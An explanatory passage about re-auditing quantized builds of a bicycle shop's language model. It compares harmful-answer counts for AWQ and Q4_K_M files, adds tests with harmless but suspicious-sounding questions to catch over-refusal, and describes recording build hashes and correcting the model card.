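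According to the record, the team calibrated AWQ only on conversations about bicycles, which is a possible cause. The auditor builds two replacements from the merged file. The AWQ build, now calibrated on general text, gives 33 harmful answers, and the GGUF build, in Q4_K_M format, gives 24. The improvement under AWQ suggests that the calibration data contributed, though a single build can't prove it.

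The team chose Q4_K_M partly for its score on these 440 requests, so the auditor tests it again on requests from another source, along with 100 harmless questions that sound suspicious. For a bicycle shop, these should include how to remove a lock after losing the key. If the model refuses to answer that, it has become less useful to the shop, even if its safety score has improved.

Testing the five versions and two replacements takes a little over two hours at the speed of Kadadekar's 51-row study. The auditor's time costs far more than the computing, and a complete record saves most of that time. A short script can record the hashes, software versions and settings every time the team builds a file.

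The shop replaces the file and corrects its card. On the new card, it gives the score for the Q4_K_M file next to that file's hash and states that the team trained with only one seed, so the result applies to this checkpoint and not to the recipe. It also keeps the 13.0% for the old AWQ file, because customers may still be running that file.
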